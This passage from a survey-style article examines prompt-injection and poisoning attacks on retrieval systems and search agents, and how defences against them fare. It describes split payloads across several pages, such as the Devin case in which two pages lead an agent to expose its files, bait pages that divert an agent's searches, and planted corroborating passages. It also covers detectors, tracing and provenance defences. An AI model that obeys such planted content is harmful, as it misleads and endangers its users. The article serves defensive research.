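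The chain-link pages had a less consistent effect. Removing them made no difference with Qwen on 2WikiMultihopQA, and adding more didn't always help. With QwQ on HotpotQA, success rose from 26% with one chain-link page to 51% with three, then fell to 31% with four. The full-sequence figures use the best length for each setting, so an attacker who had to guess the length would do somewhat worse.

The attack also reduced correct answers when the last page was missing. Qwen's replies on HotpotQA normally contained the correct answer 68% of the time, but only 24% of the time after the bait and chain-link pages diverted the search.

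Hiding the agent's searches from users is only a partial defence, as attacks on WebThinker still succeeded 23% to 38% of the time when the attacker couldn't see them. On HotpotQA, Spotlighting reduced the success rate from 64% to 22% with Llama 3.3 70B in ReAct, but only from 39% to 28% with Qwen. RAGDefender reduced it from 51% to 10% with QwQ, but with Qwen the rate was 47%, higher than without a defence. The researchers did not adapt the pages to any of these defences.

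### One document at a time

Several of these attacks can get past a defence that reads each document separately. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using a classification of prompt injections along nine dimensions. One dimension, fragmentation, is whether an attack fits in one payload or needs complementary instructions or data from several. The team is different from those behind AuthChain and *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*.

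They illustrate a split payload with a publicly documented attack on Devin, a coding agent. Instructions on one web page led the agent to start a local server for its files and visit a second page. Instructions on the second page led it to open that server to the internet and pass on the address. Starting a local server is an ordinary step in software development, and a page about making a server public may mention no private files. The attack combined completion with calling up, because exposing the files required both pages and the first page sent the agent to the second.

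A detector that scores each input separately doesn't score the combination. Lowering its threshold doesn't solve this, because part of the attack may look no more suspicious than a genuine page, so the detector would remove both. Chang and colleagues suggest that detection may require linking information across sources and remembering earlier interactions.

The amount of work depends on when the system compares passages. Ten retrieved passages form 45 pairs, which software could plausibly check. The 6,296 chunks in Banerjee and colleagues' news collection form about 19.8 million pairs, too many for a language model to read every time someone adds a document. Checking for three-part attacks would require many more comparisons.

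Comparing documents also helps only if the system checks for the relation the attack relies on. MIS and RAGDefender both compare passages, but MIS checks for contradiction and RAGDefender for similarity. Detecting InceptionRAG would require finding pages that jointly imply an answer. Legitimate pages do this too, as when a returns policy is spread over two pages, so the system would also need another reason to distrust one of the pages, such as who wrote it.

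Chang and colleagues examined nine prompt injection benchmarks, including AgentDojo and LLMail-Inject, and found that most consist mainly of single-payload attacks. They describe StepJack, which tests agents that operate graphical interfaces, as the one that studies attacks split across several pieces of content.

They also checked whether the benchmarks combine properties. Each of the nine dimensions has two categories, so the number of ways to pair categories from different dimensions is

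$$\binom{9}{2}\times 2^2=144$$

Nineteen of these pairings (13%) appeared in none of the benchmarks. Of the 36 that combine two of the less common categories, such as an attack that is both split and hidden from the user, 15 were missing from all of them. A defence could therefore do well on all nine benchmarks without facing some kinds of split payload.

Such gaps can hide weaknesses. GPT-5.6-Luna resisted all 40 attacks that the researchers selected from AgentDojo. When they rewrote the attacks to combine three other properties, such as acting only if a stated condition was met, 17.5% succeeded. They did not test split versions of these attacks, so the success rate for those is unknown.

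Corroboration seems to fall outside this classification, because five pages that each support a 10-day return period don't depend on one another the way two halves of an attack do. The benchmarks also concern planted instructions, so even complete coverage of split payloads would provide little evidence about pages that only state falsehoods.

### Getting every part into the prompt

A split payload works only if every part reaches the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues tested three retrievers, both of their planted documents reached the top ten for 95% to 100% of questions. When they reworded the questions but left the documents unchanged, one retriever still returned both at least 99.8% of the time.

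These rates are much higher than the 19% that Banerjee and colleagues measured with ordinary news articles, probably because both InceptionRAG documents start with the user's question. An attacker who knew only that clerks ask about returns would find this harder, but no test of InceptionRAG covers that case.

Attackers can also plant spare attribute documents, any one of which can supply the missing fact. The planted documents then support as well as complete one another. On MS-MARCO, using five attribute documents instead of one raised InceptionRAG's success rate from 84% to 97%.

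Wording planted documents so that they are retrieved together can make them easier to spot. In one experiment by Thornton (2026), the retriever returned the planted documents together in all 25 trials, but the attack scored zero for stealth every time. Knowledge of the collection also seems to matter. In a preliminary case study with 156,000 documents from a network security company, Thornton found that attacks not adapted to the collection never succeeded, while adapted documents always ranked first or second in the search results.

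KidnapRAG's first bait page is probably the hardest to get retrieved, because it competes with genuine pages in an ordinary search. Choi and colleagues assume that the search engine has already indexed the planted pages. They acknowledge that slow indexing, source filters and the reputation of established sites could all hinder the attack on the open web. A staff wiki has fewer of these obstacles.

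### Reading the pages apart

Voting over separately read passages, as in RobustRAG, should stop InceptionRAG. Zhang and colleagues tested such a defence, HODOR, and it lowered the attack's success rate on every dataset. But like RobustRAG, it noticeably reduced accuracy on HotpotQA when there was no attack.

HODOR may not stop every attack, even in principle, because the attribute document alone might mislead a model. That document begins with the user's question, such as "How many days does a customer have to return a kettle?", and later gives the false answer about something else, such as 10 days for coffee makers. A model that misses the switch might answer 10 without the bridge document.

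Voting is weaker against corroboration because each planted page can add a vote. PoisonedRAG succeeded more often against RobustRAG as the number of planted passages rose. Five separate pages could add five votes, whereas ToxicRAG's invented consensus would add only one because it sits in one document. Neither Pereira and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues tested their attacks against voting, so what follows is inference. Micro-Collaborative Poisoning might get fewer than five votes, because a model that reads a page alone may reply "I don't know" if the page only hints at the answer. Perhaps only the page with the explicit claim would produce a vote. An attacker could make every page explicit, but that would make the pages easier to notice.

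Reading pages separately would probably not help against KidnapRAG if the agent still chose its next search freely, since a single bait page is enough to suggest one. The system could instead choose the next search by a vote across the pages. That might work when one bait page appears among several genuine ones, but KidnapRAG planted five pages for each search, which could be enough to win the vote.

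The system could also refuse to search for names that don't appear in the user's question. The assistant would then never look up Notice 12, but it couldn't follow a legitimate reference either. If the genuine page put kettles in returns class B and another page gave the return period for that class, a clerk who asked only about kettles would get no answer.

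## 2025–2026: Detecting, tracing and containing planted documents

Voting and isolation change how the model reads its passages, which somewhat worsens legitimate answers that need two pages. Other recent defences don't change how the model reads. Some search for planted documents before the model answers, and some search for them after a user has reported a wrong answer. Others limit the effects of the few that are expected to get through.

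### Reading one passage

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, turned a weakness of language models into a test for planted instructions. Their software makes up a random seven-character key, tells a detection model to repeat the key while ignoring the text that follows, and then adds the passage. With *k* for the key, *s* for the instruction, *x* for the passage and *g* for the detection model, the rule is

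$$x \text{ is contaminated if } k\notin g(s\oplus x)$$

The model should still return the key after reading an ordinary page about kettles. If the page contains an instruction to reply in verse, the model may return a verse instead, and the missing key reveals the instruction.

A model that ignores planted orders would be useless here, so the researchers trained theirs to be easier to distract. They alternated between two steps. An optimiser first looked for wording that made the application's own model obey while the detector still repeated the key. The researchers then retrained the detector on those texts and on clean ones, to minimise

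$$-\,\ell\big(k,\,g(s\oplus x_{\text{attack}})\big)+\beta\,\ell\big(k,\,g(s\oplus x_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

where $\ell$ is large when the output is far from the key and $\beta$ sets how much false alarms matter.

In their tests, with seven kinds of task and nine existing attacks, DataSentinel raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of contaminated texts. It also caught attacks adapted to it, provided that the planted task differed from the application's own. It did less well when the two tasks were the same, as they are in the shop's case. The shop's assistant answers questions about returns, and a page that gives a 10-day period answers such a question without containing any instruction that could distract the detector.

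*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an off-the-shelf model as a guardrail. The model checks each tool result for injected instructions before the assistant reads it, and copies out any it finds. The copy may differ from the original in spacing or punctuation, so the software ignores both when it searches the tool result for the copied words, then deletes the matching text. The assistant continues with the rest. The method is separate from the company of the same name that reported the Slack AI flaw.

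They tested this on the 629 attack cases in AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the assistant. An attack counted as successful if the assistant carried out every step of the attacker's task. The last column gives the share of cases in which the assistant finished the user's task and did not carry out the attacker's:

| Defence | False alarms | Attacks missed | Attack success rate | User's task completed |
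|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0% | 72.0% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 76.4% |
| DataSentinel | 0.1% | 48.8% | 38.6% | 46.4% |
| Tool Filter, which restricts the tools available | – | – | 0.8% | 18.8% |

DataSentinel missed nearly half of these attacks, a far higher share than in its own tests. The adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues evaded it every time.

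PromptArmor's performance depends heavily on which guardrail model it uses. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of attacks until the researchers added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions. The smallest Qwen3 model flagged 63% of clean texts, and when it reasoned before answering, it missed 76% of attacks instead. The 32-billion-parameter version performed nearly as well as GPT-4.1.

To test the defence against adaptive attacks, Shi and colleagues used a tool that generates attack templates and refines them based on their success rate. The five templates that worked best against the defended assistant succeeded 0.3% of the time. Without the defence, they succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 70% for templates tuned on an undefended assistant. Tuning the templates to avoid detection therefore seems to have weakened them and gained little in return. This is encouraging, but it comes from one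 automated search, whereas Nasr and colleagues used several kinds of search as well as human attackers.

Neither method has much to detect when the attacker's text contains no instruction. One of the detectors in Zhu's tests caught only 2% of forged labels, and there is even less to detect in a plain false statement.

### Ten planted chunks in a million

Even a very accurate detector can be of little use when planted documents are rare. Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 chunks, of which 10 are planted. A detector catches 99% of planted chunks and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. It will flag 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 planted chunks and 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 genuine ones, so the chance that a flagged chunk is planted is

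$$\frac{9.9}{9.9+9{,}999.9}\approx 0.1\%$$

Someone who spent two minutes on each alert would need more than 330 hours to find the ten. Half of the alerts would be true only if the false-alarm rate fell to about one in 100,000.

A second check with the same error rates would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. About 10 planted chunks and 100 genuine ones would then fail both. But two detectors that read the same wording will often make the same mistakes. A record of who uploaded the chunk and when is more likely to provide independent evidence.

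This calculation requires a defence's false-alarm rate, the share of genuine passages it would discard, but published evaluations often omit it. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) surveyed 21 evaluations of RAG poisoning defences and found that 12 gave no false-alarm rate at the threshold the defence would use in practice. The paper's own measurements, on retrieved documents from four corpora, ranged from 0.3% for a perplexity threshold to 42% for a filter that looks for contradictions, with TrustRAG's similarity stage at 24%.

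The detection rates may also overstate how well the filters work. At least eight of the 21 evaluations used planted texts that begin with the target question, as PoisonedRAG's do, and a filter can learn to detect only the repeated question. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's own texts, the retriever still found 93% of them, but the miss rate of a filter called RAGuard rose from 19% to 76%.

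Another of their tests shows how a single summary score can hide such a failure. Researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random planted text as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Kumar and Sahaym padded planted medical texts with shuffled words until they were as long as the genuine ones. Their own detector still ranked these texts above most genuine ones, with an AUROC of 0.953, but their scores had dropped so far that it missed 98.6% of them at its usual threshold. A lower threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine texts reduced the share missed to 32%.

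The paper doesn't offer that detector as a defence, because an attacker who knew about it could get 97.7% of planted texts past it. Its measure of how a test set was built also predicts individual results poorly, getting the direction wrong in 40 of 90 cases. The deletion test is more convincing because it changed only one thing.

### Passages that are too alike

A detector that compares passages can work even when they contain no instructions or odd wording. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2026) presents one called CoordGuard, built specifically to detect planted passages that support the same false answer. It takes the question and the retrieved passages as input, and needs no examples of attacks or access to the model that writes the answer.

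CoordGuard first scores each pair of passages. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between passages *i* and *j*, and $s_i$ and $s_j$ are their similarities to the question, the pair's score is

$$W_{ij}=S_{ij}\,\min(s_i,s_j)$$

Suppose two planted pages about kettle returns have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and of 0.85 and 0.8 to the clerk's question. Their score is their similarity to each other times the lower of their similarities to the question, or 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The genuine returns page and a page on delivery might have a similarity of 0.6 to each other, and of 0.85 and 0.5 to the question, for a score of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Using the lower similarity keeps a highly relevant page from making up for a partner that is about something else.

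The software links pairs whose scores stand well above the median for that question. Each set of *n* linked passages then gets a score of its own,

$$\Phi=D\times R\times \log(1+n)$$

where *D* is the average similarity within the set and *R* its average similarity to the question. CoordGuard either always removes the set with the highest score, or does so only when the score exceeds a threshold derived from ordinary questions.

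Li and colleagues planted three passages for each of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, with five retrieved and Qwen2.5-7B as the model. The attack success rate here is the share of replies containing the false answer, among questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top five:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 32.8% |
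| RobustRAG | 51.2% | 21.6% |
| TrustRAG, similarity filter only | 31.3% | 29.9% |
| CoordGuard with a threshold | 33.1% | 31.5% |
| CoordGuard, always removing a set | 16.7% | 19.2% |

The method in the bottom row had a low attack success rate but lost more than a third of the correct answers. The version with a threshold kept nearly all of them but stopped no more attacks than TrustRAG's older filter. With a stricter threshold, attack success was 26.7% and accuracy was 30.2%, both somewhat better than TrustRAG's.

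Stopping the attacker's answer also didn't usually restore the right one. Of the questions on which the attack had succeeded, the version that always removed passages answered 21% correctly, kept the false answer for 12% and gave some other answer to 61%. Replacing the removed passages with lower-ranked ones raised the correct share to 40%, but the researchers had arranged for the lower ranks to contain no planted text.

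Most of the lost accuracy came from questions whose evidence was all in one source, because CoordGuard removed the set of passages that supported the correct answer. A company wiki with one page on returns, divided into overlapping chunks, would probably have the same problem. The loss on HotpotQA was under two points.

CoordGuard remained fairly effective when the attacker adapted. Attack success rose from 18% to 22% when the attacker chose candidate passages that lowered the suspicion score, and reached 29% when the passages were written to coordinate less. Giving each passage a different argument for the same false answer strengthened the attack only when the system had no defence, because every passage still discussed the subject of the question. Nobody has yet optimised an attack against the whole defended system. InceptionRAG's paired documents might be similar enough to form a set,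 since both start with the user's question, but documents that lead from one search to the next would not appear together in a single set of results.

The threshold also has a base-rate problem. At one setting, CoordGuard intervened on 51% of attacked questions and 10% of clean ones. If one question in 1,000 is attacked, 100,000 questions would produce about 51 justified interventions and 9,990 unjustified ones.

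*GuardRAG* (2026) uses the same kind of evidence. It retrieves extra passages, removes duplicates, clusters the rest and discards suspicious clusters. In 896 of 900 cases, the planted documents lay closer to one another than to genuine ones. This comparison doesn't show how closely genuine documents cluster among themselves, which is what causes false alarms. Li and colleagues note that geometric evidence tests whether documents are coordinated, not whether they are true.

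### From a wrong answer to its source

A tracing method waits until something has gone wrong. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), the method is RAGForensics, and it starts with a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It works in rounds:

1. The system's own retriever returns the top *k* texts for the question.
2. A language model reads each text with the question and the wrong answer, and decides whether the text would cause that answer. Its instructions tell it to set aside its own knowledge of the facts.
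3. The software removes the texts judged to be planted and searches again.
4. The rounds end when the model has accepted *k* texts as genuine.

Repeating the search matters because an attacker may have planted more than one false page. If the shop deleted only the false notice, another false page could take its place in the top results.

Tracing a known wrong answer is much easier than scanning a corpus, since the software has a specific target and only a few dozen texts to examine. Zhang and colleagues report that RAGForensics withstood two attacks designed to evade it. But when researchers used RAGForensics as a filter against InceptionRAG, the attack still succeeded about half the time. A judge that reads one text at a time may not flag a page about coffee makers, because the page can look harmless on its own.

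Other methods measure how much each passage contributed to an answer. A simple one is to remove a passage and see whether the answer changes. This works when the model needs two pages to make an inference, because removing either one breaks it. It fails when several pages make the same claim and any one of them is enough to mislead the model. If three such pages each give 10 days, removing one doesn't change the answer, so all three appear to have had no effect.

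Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, avoid this by averaging over every combination. With *N* for the set of *n* passages and $v(A)$ equal to 1 if the subset *A* produces the false answer and 0 if it doesn't, the credit of passage *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{A\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(A\cup\{i\})-v(A)\big]$$

Each of the three agreeing pages now gets a third of the credit, and each of two complementary pages gets half. But this method takes too much computation, because fifty passages have $2^{50}$ subsets, or about a million billion, and each would need its own run of the model.

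*TracLLM* (2025) uses a guided search to limit the work of finding the texts that contributed most to a model's output, and combines several contribution scores to reduce noise. *AttnTrace* (2025) traces these texts using the model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. Both papers report better results than earlier attribution methods.

A document can contribute heavily to an answer without being malicious. When the assistant correctly answers "30 days", the genuine page should have the highest score. So someone first has to notice that an answer is wrong, and a clerk who gets "10 days" from the official assistant has little reason to check. Zhang and colleagues point out that some reported errors don't come from an attack, so their system also tries to recognise mistakes that came from the model itself.

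Agentic retrieval adds more steps for an investigator to trace. RAGForensics searches with the user's question, and that search would not find Notice 12 or its annex. An investigator would need a log of every search the agent made and what it had read before each one. The page that gave the 10-day return period would be easy to find in that log, but the bait page that led the agent there would be harder to spot because it might not mention a return period.

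### Who wrote the page

Provenance records make it unnecessary to judge a text by its wording. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about building rules. The system repeated fabricated amendment notices in every case tested. The most effective defence was to index only documents whose hashes matched those on a list of approved documents. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text.

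A signature also shows who approved a text. The signer uses a private key to produce a code for that exact text, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In *VectorSmuggle*, Wanger (2026) applies this to embeddings with the VectorPin protocol, which signs a record containing the embedding model's name and hashes of the source text and vector. The check fails if someone later changes the vector or replaces the text or model. None of the seven vector stores he surveyed had such a feature built in.

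VectorPin's guarantee starts only when content is signed. Wanger acknowledges that it fails if an attacker steals the key or gets hostile content signed during ingestion. The shop's false notice would probably pass too, because a real member of staff wrote it from a real account. The signature would correctly identify the author and prove that nobody had changed the 10-day figure since signing.

A verified author can also make an honest mistake or copy a figure from an unverified ticket. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a related failure on the web, where systems score sites by their authority. A respected site's high score is little evidence that an edited page on it can be trusted. Excluding all user-written content would lose much genuine experience and still miss edits to other pages. Checking citations doesn't help either, because a false page does support the false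 answer that cites it. Users may still take such citations as proof, according to *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

*Standing, Not Truth* (2026) argues that agents choosing between products need to check whether a source has authority over the subject of its claim. Across twelve published defences, it finds checks on whether a source is trusted, whether the evidence changed the answer and whether the action serves the user. A seller's claim about a competitor can pass all three, and only a check on whether the seller is entitled to make that claim would stop it.

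Telling the model who is speaking did not work, as the agent repeated the label but still reasoned from the claim. Software outside the model would therefore have to enforce the rule, such as by letting only the customer service team's pages answer questions about return periods. That is feasible for a few important facts, but somebody has to decide who owns each one and keep the list up to date.

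CoordGuard and GuardRAG are designed to detect coordinated documents, but there appears to be no comparable detector built specifically for forged authority. Part of the reason may be that researchers have paid more attention to attacks. In the survey by Mu and colleagues, data poisoning attacks make up 28% of the RAG security literature and general defence frameworks 15%. A detector for forged authority may also be the wrong thing to build, since the text "approved by head office" is the same whether or not it is true.

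### Limits on what a document can cause

*SAFE-Mem* (2026), a design for agents that store what they read, comes closest to a defence against forged authority. It sets a text's authority by the channel through which the text arrived, and does not attempt detection. Every sentence from an outside document gets the level "description", even if it imitates a message from the user. When the software extracts a claim to store, the claim gets the lowest level of any text in view at the time.

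For a stored claim *e*, let $\alpha(e)$ be that level, and let $\kappa(e)$ depend on how a model has labelled the claim. The agent may use the claim for a request *q* that requires authority $u(q)$ only if

$$\min\big(\kappa(e),\,\alpha(e)\big)\ \ge\ u(q)$$

If the request needs more than "description", an outside document can't qualify, because the minimum can never exceed $\alpha(e)$. This holds even if the model assigns a wrong label or an attacker plants several copies. Only an endorsement from someone with authority can raise the level, and the software looks for it in that person's own messages.

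CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, and FIDES, by researchers at Microsoft, apply a similar idea to agents that use tools. Both date from 2025 and use information-flow control, in which labels follow data wherever it goes. In CaMeL, one model sees the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program to carry out the request. Another model reads the untrusted text but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. FIDES labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and blocks actions the labels don't allow. It can also hide untrusted text from the model that plans the work.

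Suppose the shop's assistant could issue refunds. A policy might forbid any refund whose amount or recipient depends on text from a support ticket. The software would then block such a refund whatever instructions or forged labels a planted ticket contained. This guarantee depends on correct labels and a sensible policy, not on the model detecting an attack.

Such limits prevent assistants from completing some legitimate tasks, because the right steps can depend on what a document contains. For example, a manager may ask an assistant to do whatever a supplier's email requests. A plan made before anyone reads the email can't include the right steps, and a strict policy would block steps chosen afterwards. In tests by Shi and colleagues, Tool Filter, a much cruder restriction, cut attack success to 0.8%, but assistants completed only 19% of the users' tasks, probably because it removed tools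 they needed. CaMeL and FIDES make finer distinctions, so the 19% figure isn't an estimate of how many tasks assistants would complete under them.

None of this stops the assistant from telling the clerk "10 days". Answering requires no forbidden action, and the answer is supposed to depend on the documents. The SAFE-Mem guarantee has the same gap, since it covers only requests that need more than descriptive authority. The software could label the answer "based on unverified text", but if the whole wiki counts as unverified, every answer would carry that warning.

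Advice is vulnerable in the same way. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a provider add instructions to the content about its own product. The instructions told the agent to favour the product, link it to what the agent knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. They didn't change any facts about the product or give the agent new permissions, and a system that checked only for forbidden actions would have found none. With GPT-5 as the agent, the share of simulated users who chose the product rose by 34 to 77 percentage points on average, depending on the environment. Real people might resist more.

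### Why retrieval is hard to secure

Many of the signals a defender might look for also appear in a well-kept wiki. Customer service labels its genuine notices "official", staff guides cite those notices, new policies replace old ones, and pages on the same subject resemble one another. A filter that removes pages with these signals will often remove the best evidence.

Retrieved text also has to influence the answer. When a document gives a new return period, for example, the developer wants the model to change its answer.

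Chunking can cause false answers even without an attacker. The customer service team might keep a history of its policy on one page, with a 10-day period under the heading "Before 2020". If the chunk loses that heading, it gives the model a false answer from a genuine, correctly signed document, and the signature doesn't prevent this because it covers the whole page, while the model receives only the chunk.

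Labels can disappear when software stores a summary. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page whose hidden text names a company as the official provider of emergency bookings, and saves the claim in its own notes as a fact. A month later, when the user's flight is cancelled, the assistant recommends the company.

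Forcepoint proposes to store each memory with its source, a risk score and a record of whether the user confirmed it, and to hold back memories that contradict existing ones. This should make poisoning harder, but the contradiction check would miss a false claim about a subject with no existing entry. In the construction study, filtering left a similar gap. The filter removed the original chunks, but descriptions extracted from the documents during indexing still reached the prompt, so the check has to come before indexing. SAFE-Mem keeps the authority label on stored claims, but it could be too cautious, since one support ticket in context would lower the authority of everything extracted alongside it.

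David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection, because models have no firm internal boundary between instructions and data. He advises designers to limit the damage a model can do when an injection succeeds.

Some researchers expect better models to make up for this. Shi and colleagues argue that PromptArmor will improve whenever general models do, without extra work. The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 supports them. But a small failure rate is different from a boundary when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.34% chance of success, the rate in their adaptive test, 200 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

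$$1-(1-0.0034)^{200}\approx 49\%$$

Layered defences also let some attacks through. Ahmed and colleagues combined a filter on the user's message, a ranking of instructions by source and a check on the output. This cut attack success from 71.4% to 11.3%, with 4.8% false alarms. The best single layer in their comparison was 27 points worse.

Designers of systems such as CaMeL have a stronger reply. They accept that the model can't enforce the boundary and use ordinary software to enforce it. For actions, this is quite close to what parameterised queries did for databases, and it fits David C's advice to limit the damage. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much useful work the system can still do under these restrictions.

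The comparison with SQL is less useful for false answers, because parameterised queries don't check whether the data is true. If someone entered a false return period of 10 days in a database, a secure query would still give the clerk the wrong answer. Shops usually protect such a table by letting very few people edit it. An assistant that searches the staff wiki, old support tickets and suppliers' websites lacks that protection, but it can answer questions that no table covers.
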